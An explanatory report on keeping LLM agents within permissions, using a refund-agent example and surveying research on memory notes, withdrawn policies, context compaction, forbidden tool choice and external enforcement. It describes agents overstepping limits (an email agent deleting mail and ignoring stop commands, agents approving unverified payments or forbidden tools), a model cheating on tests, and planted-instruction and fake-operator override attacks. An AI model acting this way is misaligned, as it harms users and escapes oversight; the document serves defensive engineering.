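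A note can also be too effective. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user objected with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a far more serious task, where the agent had good reason to ask the user or run a check before acting. In one example, a payment run of $1.2 million was about to go to an unverified account.

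Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never went ahead unchecked. With them, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The agent had recorded a user's reasonable request about a chore as a general rule, without any attack on either model. A model that Liang and colleagues used as a judge rated 93.0% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction.

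Better wording might not be enough to fix this. The judge's ratings did not consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions, so a shop that reviewed its agent's notes could still miss the dangerous ones. Unsafe actions also rose to between 10% and 60% for the same two models when the researchers loaded the full transcript of the chore, which preserved exactly what the user had asked for. Some of the overgeneralising therefore happens when the model reads its memory, not only when it writes it.

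These tasks were simulated, and every note was loaded automatically. A product that searches a large store for relevant notes might never retrieve a remark about a to-do file during a payment run. Newer models are not clearly immune, though. In a related experiment, agents wrote notes while correctly repairing out-of-date software tests. On a benchmark whose tests conflict with the written specification, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated to pass 74% of the time with those notes, up from 29% without them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

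If the refund agent kept notes, it could turn a manager's remark about a $6 mug ("just refund it, no need to ask") into a standing instruction not to ask about refunds. The remark itself would be sensible, and the note would contain nothing malicious for a filter to detect.

### Rules that someone has withdrawn

When a restriction changes, a memory store may keep the old version. Many stores mark a fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it, but keep it so that people can later see what the store contained at a given time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined whether the mark has any effect when an agent reads the store.

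The study tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. It loaded each with a withdrawn policy that permitted a harmful action and a current policy that prohibited it. It then queried each store with an ordinary question about the subject and passed the retrieved text to a model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The model received no dates or validity marks, because applications commonly use such stores without them. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten trials for each combination.

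The main figures for unsafe actions come from two of the five systems, the ones that returned a policy whose withdrawal mark the researchers had confirmed and could see. Graphiti did this by default. The other, mem0, normally filters out expired records, but the researchers switched that filter off to test its effect. Both systems returned the withdrawn policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The models chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. They never chose it when mem0's normal filter was on.

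The average hides enormous differences between scenarios. Each row below covers 180 trials.

| Unsafe action that the old text permitted or ordered | Rule against it in the prompt? | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Export personal data to an outside company | No | 94.4% |
| Roll back the live system at once | No | 87.8% |
| Approve a software release with one reviewer | No | 77.8% |
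| Grant access, following a stored instruction | No | 63.9% |
| Delete all backups | Yes | 46.1% |
| Read out a full card number | Yes | 13.9% |
| Transfer money above the limit | Yes | 3.9% |
| Grant access without a second login step | Yes | 0.6% |
| Delete audit logs | Yes | 0.0% |

The models took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where the prompt contained no rule and in 12.9% of trials where the prompt explicitly prohibited it. The study can't show how much of this difference the rules caused, because Shen and colleagues never ran the same scenario with and without its rule. The two groups contained different scenarios with different actions to choose from, and each scenario with a rule also included two irrelevant facts. A model might also refuse some of the prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, without any instruction.

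The 12.9% violation rate depends heavily on one scenario, deleting backups, which accounts for 83 of the 116 violations. Without it, the rate falls to 4.6%. Its rule was the only one with an exception, for written approval from the chief information security officer, and its withdrawn policy was the only one that included a statement that it took precedence over others. Either feature might explain the scenario's high rate, but the study's design cannot separate their effects. The study does show that a prohibition in the prompt sometimes fails when the memory store supplies a contrary text.

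Asking the models to disregard outdated facts reduced unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the retrieved text showed which of the two policies was outdated. Filtering out the marked records before the models saw them reduced unsafe actions to zero.

This kind of filter needs a mark that it can read, and often there is none. When the researchers supplied the policy change as plain text and left each system to infer that one rule had replaced another, mem0, langmem and cognee did not record the old rule's withdrawal in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four, and Zep recorded it in six but did not pass the mark on to applications.

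Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It first removes any record that the store has marked as withdrawn. Then, if two records on the same subject conflict, for example because they contain different amounts, it removes the older one. If it cannot tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version assumed that the lower-ranked record was older. On a store without dates, that version removed the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, and unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

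Where the store supplied marks, the guard did exactly as well as the filter because it reads the same field. Where the marks were missing, its own effect varied by store. On mem0 it prevented every unsafe action, whereas the filter allowed 5 and 24 out of 810 in the two configurations. On Zep it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. On cognee and Graphiti it did slightly worse than no defence at all, partly because it sometimes removed current rules along with old ones.

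Agents can also defeat the filter by writing to the store themselves. In another experiment on Graphiti, an agent followed a withdrawn policy and the researchers saved its decision as a new record. The filter still removed the old policy, but the decision counted as current, and later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the decision instead went through Graphiti's normal intake, the system stored only 43 of 358 such records, and the unsafe rate was 8% to 13%. The same intake process might also drop records of refusals, which would make the store less useful for keeping restrictions.

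A second agent reading the same store did not work as a safeguard. With the filter off, a reviewing agent that had to work out the right action for itself chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had chosen it. The reviewer's query had also retrieved the withdrawn policy.

The shop can avoid most of this by keeping its refund limit in the policy store and out of the agent's memory. If an old note with a limit of $250 appears in the agent's context, the agent may request a $250 refund, but the payment service will not pay it.

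## Is it enough to repeat the rules in every prompt?

The easiest way to restrict the refund agent is to write the rules into the instructions the harness sends at the start of every session. This requires no memory between sessions, and nobody has to build an enforcement point.

Repeating the rules in every prompt can fail in two ways. A rule may drop out of the context during a long session, so the model makes later decisions without it. The model may also request a forbidden action while the rule is still in its context. Software can restore a missing rule, but that doesn't prevent the second kind of failure.

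### An instruction lost in a full inbox

The best-known case of a missing rule comes from Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on 23 February. Yue had connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. By her account, the agent lost the instruction at that point and started deleting. Her screenshot shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on and then told it to stop three times, while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

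The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the cause as reported by Yue and lists one press article. Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. Her account doesn't establish whether the harness failed to pass them to the model while commands were running or the model received them and carried on.

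Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

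The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost it and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it, so keeping the instruction helped a great deal but did not always prevent deletions.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. One possible reason deletions continued, even with the rule in the latest message, is that a summary can also misdescribe the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam.

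### How a summary loses a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across nine tasks and seven models from different developers. In each episode, a message early in the conversation set a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on emails to anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the agent received a request that would break the rule if completed in the obvious way. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the main result did not depend on anyone's judgement.

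The 1,323 episodes covered seven conditions, with 189 in each. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After a single compaction, the agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 47% when agents had never been given the rule, so compaction erased nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes after compaction, while GLM-5.1 never did.

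To find out whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen had another model check whether each summary kept the rule. Among the compacted episodes it examined, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. The summaries that lost the rule might also have been worse in other ways, but a test on GLM-5.1 makes it unlikely that this explains the difference. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. Chen also found that someone who can add text to what an agent reads can deliberately make the loss of a rule more likely.

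The model that writes the summary can differ from the model that acts on it. Chen tested every combination of three models in these two roles, using five tasks with company-specific rules. Each cell below shows the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
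| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record in the main test came largely from its summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. That goes a little too far, because DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Still, a shop that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could see more violations without changing the agent.

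The increase also depended on the type of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation and by 6 points for norms that models tend to follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction removes only the text of the rules, so models still largely follow norms they learned in training. In the task closest to the refund agent's work, which set a $100 spending limit, violations rose by 43 points.

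Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which affects these figures. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% kept it and the violation rate was 28%. On the other hand, most of the tests used only one compaction. In a separate test, the violation rate rose to 78% after four compactions.

### Stronger models and real sessions

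More capable models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original, accessing the internet, and wrapping the original in new code. Although the prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary lacked about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth lacked about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule could not return.

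Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Salle and colleagues could not show that losing rules led to cheating, because the cheating they observed had begun before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

They then examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these, losing only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets which feature it is building can often find out from its half-finished files, but a file it must not touch contains no record of that instruction.

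Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, far below the 81%, but their test was very different. They mostly used open-weight models, and they inserted an artificial constraint near the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated material. In real sessions, many of the requirements were the task itself. Prohibitions, which matter most for access control, were kept at a rate below 81% but well above 17%.

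Shortening the context without rewriting it can also remove rules, depending on what gets cut. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rules disappear because compaction rewrites the context, and that shortening it without rewriting would be safer. But in Chen's comparison of methods, deleting the oldest messages was the worst, with 38% violations, while a method that always kept the opening message, which contained the rule, had none.

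### Keeping the rule in place

The simplest protection is to put the rule in a part of the context that compaction leaves unchanged. Many harnesses keep the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and summarise only what follows. Chen delivered the same rules through different channels, using three models and the five tasks with company-specific rules. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came as a user's instruction, by 45 when it came from a memory store and by 33 when it came from a tool. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a preserved system message.

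This solves most of the problem for the refund agent. The shop's standing limits belong in the system message, and a conversation about one cracked lamp will seldom be long enough for compaction anyway. A rule introduced during the session can still be lost in compaction, such as a supervisor's instruction not to refund this order until a photograph arrives.

Chen's remedy is to pin such rules. The harness copies the rule into a separate buffer that compaction does not touch, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, negligible in a context of tens of thousands. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. Pinning also didn't make the agents overly cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

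Before the harness can pin a rule, something has to identify it as a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read every user message and add any constraint it found to a list. The list retained between 90% and 95% of the constraints, so the small model still missed some. When the harness attached the list to the summary, a model answering two-choice questions about what to do next chose the compliant option at least 93% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing.

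Pinned rules are also only text, and how much weight they get depends on the model. When a recent message claimed to come from the operator and declared the pinned rules obsolete, violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that real rule changes need a separate channel that nobody can imitate by writing a message.

### When the model has the rule and breaks it

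*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tools for the second kind of failure. The experiment used 507 tools from services such as payments, customer records and analytics. Uppala wrote 200 adversarial tasks for agents restricted to one type of service, and designed each task so that a forbidden tool fitted the request best. The forbidden operation was explicit in some tasks and only implied in others. Other tasks included a claim of special authority or began with a harmless request. The model received between 71 and 182 tools at a time and had to choose one.

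Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it received no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all others. In the third, software removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
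|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The same instruction worked very well on Llama and poorly on Qwen, two models of similar size, so a prompt tested on one model may not work on its replacement. Claims of authority were most effective against Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, the model chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks, including one where a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics agent to process an urgent $5,000 refund. With the list in the prompt, the rate fell to 22%.

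The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because a model can't pick a tool it isn't shown and the software rejects any call to a tool outside the permitted set. This protection applies only to whole tools. The refund agent needs its refund tool, so removing other tools would not stop it from requesting $140 where the limit is $100.

The percentages in the middle column probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. Uppala forced the models to call a tool, so even a model that recognised the request as forbidden could not decline or ask a question, and the permitted tools were by design a poor fit. Two of the models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt.

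A follow-up experiment let the models choose freely and included 100 requests that the agent could not satisfy with its permitted tools. With the rules enforced only by the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 of them, so it chose a forbidden tool at most once. That is far below the 11.5% in the forced test, although the requests were different. But Haiku tended not to call tools in general, and it succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the permitted tasks in the same experiment, so it may have avoided forbidden tools partly because it called few tools at all. Llama called no tool in only 13 of the 100 cases and Qwen in 35. Uppala does not report how many of their calls went to forbidden tools.

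Results for stronger models are mostly better. In Chen's study, seven models released in 2026 or shortly before had the rule in their full context, and none broke it in 189 episodes. A larger run with five of them also found no violations, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.4%. The requests were plain, without the pressure that Uppala applied.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of up to 12 turns. The user set a rule at the start, such as a word limit or a required format, and the conversation moved on before the test question. The share of answers that both followed the rule and completed the task ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In 70 of the 79 failed cases (88.6%), the model could still state the rule when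 asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

Zhu and Yuan interpret this as models breaking rules that they can still recite. The figure is probably too high, because an answer that followed the rule but did the task badly also counted as a failure. In a smaller check that scored rule-following and task quality separately, 17 of the 30 failed answers had followed the rule. A cleaner test used rules that a program could verify and excluded Gemini, which had produced most of the failures. After 50 turns, the other six models could state the rule but broke it in 9.7% of cases. Most of these violations involved rules that required the model to count something in its own answer, which is harder than comparing a refund with a limit. But models can also break price limits. GPT-5.4, for example, had to avoid recommending anything above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349.

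These figures come from chat without tools, so they do not give the refund agent's error rate. They show that a model can have a rule in its context, and recall it when asked, yet not follow it in its next answer.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

A prompt that holds 96% of the time sounds reliable until someone can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

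1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The best result Uppala obtained from a prompt was a failure rate of *p* = 0.04. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, and it reaches 50% after 17 attempts. At lower failure rates, it takes more attempts to reach the same chance, as the table shows.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
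| 4% | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. Uppala's 4% does not quite meet these assumptions. Llama failed on 8 of 200 different tasks, with the software set so that the same input should always produce the same choice. A customer who repeated a single failed request 100 times would therefore keep failing. The 98% applies to 100 different requests that are as well crafted, on average, as Uppala's. It does not measure the risk from ordinary customers, who seldom try to trick the agent.

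A determined customer could do better than the formula predicts by noting which wordings came closest to working and improving on them. The refund agent can't adapt in the same way, because it remembers nothing from earlier sessions. A program that compares the requested amount with the limit doesn't need to adapt, since it refuses $140 however the customer words the request.

### Repeating an outdated rule

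Repetition can also lead a model to keep following a rule that has been withdrawn. For example, if a user tells a model to answer in bullet points and later withdraws the instruction, the model may keep using them. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls this problem "revocation inertia". In the paper's small stress test, models almost always followed the rules still in force but returned to withdrawn ones 10% to 65% of the time.

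*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied this in conversations where users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Llama 3.1 8B followed withdrawn rules about 11% to 13% of the time. Giving the model a correct list of the current rules at every turn, along with the withdrawn ones under a heading that said not to follow them, raised the rate to 38% in the harder of two test sets. With a list of only the current rules, it was 15%. Mentioning a withdrawn rule, even to cancel it, apparently made the model more likely to follow it.

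On the easier test set, a model trained to keep track of the rules correctly listed the current and withdrawn ones in 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before that training. Further training that contrasted correct answers with ones that followed a withdrawn rule reduced the rate of such errors to 4% on that set and 9% on the harder one. Varshney and Yadav tested only formatting rules and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they expect that stronger models may have much less of this problem.

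Zhu and Yuan's results support that expectation, with one exception. After a user had changed or withdrawn a rule, their seven models followed the old version in only 1 of 35 cases. When the software also inserted an outdated list of active rules into the prompt, they followed the old version in 26 of 35 (74.3%). With an updated list, they never did. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance. An outdated reminder can mislead an agent much as withdrawn records in a memory store can.

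The shop should therefore generate the prompt's rules from the current policy each time and leave out old limits. For example, "The limit is $50" is safer than "the limit is no longer $100 but $50".

### What prompts are good for

Instructions in the prompt are still useful. In Uppala's experiment, listing the permitted tools reduced Llama's forbidden choices from 132 to 8 out of 200. If an enforcement point had been checking the model's calls, it would have had 124 fewer to refuse. Each refusal takes time and requires another model call, and a customer may have to wait while the agent looks for an alternative.

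If the refund agent knows about the limit, it can offer $100 for the broken dinner set straight away, or explain that a larger refund needs a member of staff. If it doesn't know, it may promise $140, have the request refused and then have to apologise. Fewer pointless requests also make the remaining refusals more informative. If an agent with clear instructions still requests $140, a customer may be manipulating it.

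A prompt only has to list what the agent needs for its work. Uppala estimates that naming every permitted tool from a registry of 500 would take about 25,000 tokens per request. But the refund agent has only a few tools and limits, which fit into a short paragraph.

Some instructions have no software check because no simple program can decide, for example, whether a reply is polite. For these, the shop has to rely mostly on the prompt and accept some errors.

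When a rule is in both the prompt and the payment service, the two copies can differ. If the shop lowers a limit, an agent in a session that is already open may still offer a customer the old one. The payment service will reject the payment, so the customer will be unhappy but the shop won't lose the money.

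## How does a system enforce permissions outside the model?

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a $250 coffee machine that arrived broken. The refund agent may pay only $100 per order, but the model requests the full $250. Software can stop this request in four places, each with access to different information.

| Place | What it can see | What it does with the $250 request | What it misses |
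|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which agent is asking, and the tools' names and descriptions | Lets it through, because the agent needs its refund tool | Amounts, order numbers and anything else in a call |
| Check on the call | The agent, the session, the tool's name and the arguments | Refuses it, because $250 is over the limit | What the tool's program does after it receives the call |
| Payment service | The payment, the credential and the ledger | Refuses it, if the service knows the agent's limit | The task behind the payment |
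| Operating system and network | Files, processes and connections | Lets it through, because the refund tool may contact the payment service | What a permitted message means |

A rule about refund amounts is easy to check when the agent issues refunds through a tool call, because the call contains the amount as a number. If the agent clicked through the shop's website, a check on its actions would cover only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about those would break whenever the page changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system for browser agents that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because they show what a click would do.

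Enforcement in the other places matters when a request takes another route, such as a general web tool that can reach the payment provider. A network rule can block that connection without any refund-specific logic.

### Filtering the tool list and checking the call

Uppala, whose experiment showed that models sometimes choose forbidden tools despite their instructions, also built the proxy that removed those tools. The proxy is a program that sits between the harness and the MCP servers. Each tool in the proxy's registry has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics". Each agent presents a signed token stating its role, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use.

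When the harness requests the list of available tools, the proxy verifies the token and returns only the tools whose tags match the role. When the model later requests a tool, the proxy looks up that tool's tag and checks it against the role again before passing on the call.

On one machine, the proxy took a median of 1.523 milliseconds to answer a request for the tool list, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. The database query took most of that time. A language model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay. But these timings cover only the tool list, and a busy service with a registry elsewhere on the network would be slower.

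The check at the call is needed even though the model never saw the forbidden tools, because a tool's name is only text, which the model can invent or copy from a customer's message. The model's list of tools can also be out of date if the shop withdraws a permission while a session is open. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that hiding a tool is not enough as long as something can still call it.

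Filtering is still useful because it changes what the model attempts. In Uppala's test with 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Qwen called no tool in 35 cases when given the written rule and in 86 when given a filtered list instead. For Llama, the number rose from 13 to 29.

The list of available tools can also change during a session. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide a risky tool until the task needs it and trusted software has recorded that the conditions for using it are met. The refund tool, for example, might appear only after a staff member has confirmed the damage. A customer's claim that a manager approved the refund must not count as such a record. The protection failed when Iyer and Babu let planted text create such a record.

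### A policy for the refund agent

The shop's rules fit into a short policy. In readable pseudocode, it could look like this:

```
default: deny

forbid refund(order, amount)
    if order.under_investigation

allow read_order(order)
    if order.customer == session.customer

allow refund(order, amount)
    if order.customer == session.customer
    and amount > 0
    and ledger.refunded(order) + amount <= 100
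    and ledger.refunded_today() + amount <= 1000

allow send_mail(order, address, text)
    if order.customer == session.customer
    and address == order.customer_address
```

The model supplies only the values in the call, and everything else comes from the customer's login and the shop's records. The amount must be positive because a "refund" of minus $500 could otherwise reduce the day's total and make room for more payments.

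The enforcement point checks for a matching prohibition first, then for a matching permission. If it finds neither, it denies the request. Suppose the shop has refunded $480 today, and three customers ask about their own orders, none of which has had a refund.

| Request | Relevant fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $250 for the coffee machine | The limit is $100 per order | Deny: no permission covers this amount |
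| Refund $60 for a cracked lamp | The day's total would be $540 | Allow: every condition holds |
| Refund $40 for a vase | Staff are investigating the order for fraud | Deny: the prohibition overrides the permission |

The agent can't get around the limit by splitting the $250 into payments of $100, $100 and $50, because the rule adds earlier refunds on the order to the new amount. The daily limit is harder to enforce when several sessions run at once, because two of them could read the same total before either has paid.

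Denying by default also covers cases nobody anticipated. If a developer later adds a tool that exports the customer list, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule that allows it.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job. The shop would define the role "refund agent", list the tools it permits and assign the role to the agent. This is easy to review because anyone can look up the list. But a role that lists only tools can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $250 one, or one customer's order from another's. The shop could create a role for refunds up to $100, but creating one for every customer would be impractical.

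Attribute-based access control bases each decision on properties of the agent, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The policy above uses the amount, the order's owner and the ledger, and the shop doesn't have to change it when a new customer arrives. But all of these properties have to be correct, and nobody can list which orders the agent may refund without checking the current data.

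Many systems combine role-based and attribute-based control. Uppala calls the proxy attribute-based because its tools have tags, but the proxy considers only one property of the agent, its role. It would block an analytics agent from using the refund tool but allow the refund agent's $250 request.

### Rules drafted for each task

A shop can write one policy for its refund agent, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts the rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Software then checks every call, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule covers.

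As the agent gathers information, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. Progent automatically adopts changes that only narrow the permissions, but changes that add any need approval. In the tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to redirect an agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

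*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that text planted in a tool's result could lead the model to relax them. The solver would flag such a change, but a human reviewer would still have to recognise that it was wrong.

A more basic problem for the refund agent is that Progent assumes the user is honest and only outside material is hostile. Here the user is a customer who may be trying to get more money than she is owed, and a policy drafted from her message could permit the refund she asks for.

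The shop's limits are better placed in Progent's fixed policies, which apply to every task and take priority over the drafted rules. The shop should write its limit as a rule that forbids refunds above $100. If the fixed policy only allowed refunds up to $100, the $250 request would match no fixed rule, and Progent's published procedure passes such calls on to the drafted policy.

### Rules about where information came from

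An agent may make the same call to send an email because the user asked for it or because a web page contained an instruction to send it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system built to tell such cases apart. SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs how information may flow and the programs subject to the policy cannot change it.

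In SEAgent, each tool has labels that record, for example, whether it reads or writes, how much harm it could do and whether its output is trustworthy. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has flowed between tools, databases and other agents. It checks the graph against its rules before each tool call. One standard rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write if information from an unverified outside source has already reached the agent making it.

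With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Without it, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The policy checks averaged 3 to 6 milliseconds in two other test scenarios. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let planted instructions through.

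The refund agent would meet the same problem more often. If it read complaints through a ticket tool labelled as external and unverified, SEAgent's standard rule would block every refund that followed. Relabelling the tool as trusted would allow legitimate refunds again but also remove the protection against planted instructions. SEAgent suits tasks in which outside text should not lead to a sensitive action, but a refund agent's job is to issue refunds in response to such text.

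SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its rules. It would therefore allow a new tool to export the customer list unless an existing rule covered that action.

### A boundary that also edits the replies

A tool's reply can also do harm. A permitted request to read an order might return a stored card number or a planted instruction, either of which would enter the model's context. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda Data, address this with a boundary outside the agent, which handles both requests and replies.

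The boundary first permits a call, denies it or holds it for a person to decide. It can narrow a permitted call, for example by limiting a search to one project. When the reply arrives, the boundary removes records and fields that the agent should not have and masks sensitive text before passing the rest to the model.

The data owner's policy sets the maximum permissions, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce them. If the shop's finance team set the limit at $100, the refund agent's developers could lower it to $50 but not raise it to $250.

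In the main comparison, agents running on four models used mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. All had six data-handling rules in their prompts. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context or appeared verbatim in its answer, or if a forbidden change was carried out. The boundary reduced failures from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%. When each scenario counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

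The prompt rules mostly changed what the agents revealed. They reduced the share of runs in which the final answer contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

The boundary also reduced the share of requests the agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy denied or held for approval. The agents completed none of these. They completed 71.7% of runs on the 54 tasks where the boundary altered the exchange, and 90.0% on the five where it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work. The share of runs that completed permitted work without a leak rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, as judged by a model.

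This approach takes more preparation than a list of allowed tools because someone has to describe each tool's requests and replies precisely enough for software to find the sensitive fields. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output.

### Confining the tool's own program

A check on a tool call relies on the tool behaving as described. But a tool is a program, and on a user's computer it often runs with all of that user's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers can exploit this.

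For example, Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files, could expose passwords through calls to two approved tools. Its `git_add` tool marks files in a project for the next saved version, but it also accepted files from outside the project. An attacker who influenced the file name could make the tool mark a file of passwords. When the agent then used another tool to show the marked changes, the reply contained the passwords.

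Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and examined 4,806 in detail. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could access files, though that was not their main purpose. File access alone is only a reason to investigate further, because many such programs need to save files. The researchers then attacked selected candidates and confirmed 150 vulnerable cases.

In all 150 confirmed cases, an operating-system sandbox stopped the attack while the tool's normal function kept working. The tool could therefore do its job without the extra access in these cases. This doesn't show that sandboxes always succeed, because a case counted as confirmed only if it met both conditions.

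*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to any tool server. It gives each server a manifest listing the files, network addresses and secrets the server needs, much like the permissions of an Android app. Software outside the server enforces the manifest. In one example, a server that appears to fetch map data from Google secretly contacts another address. A manifest that permits only Google's address would block that connection.

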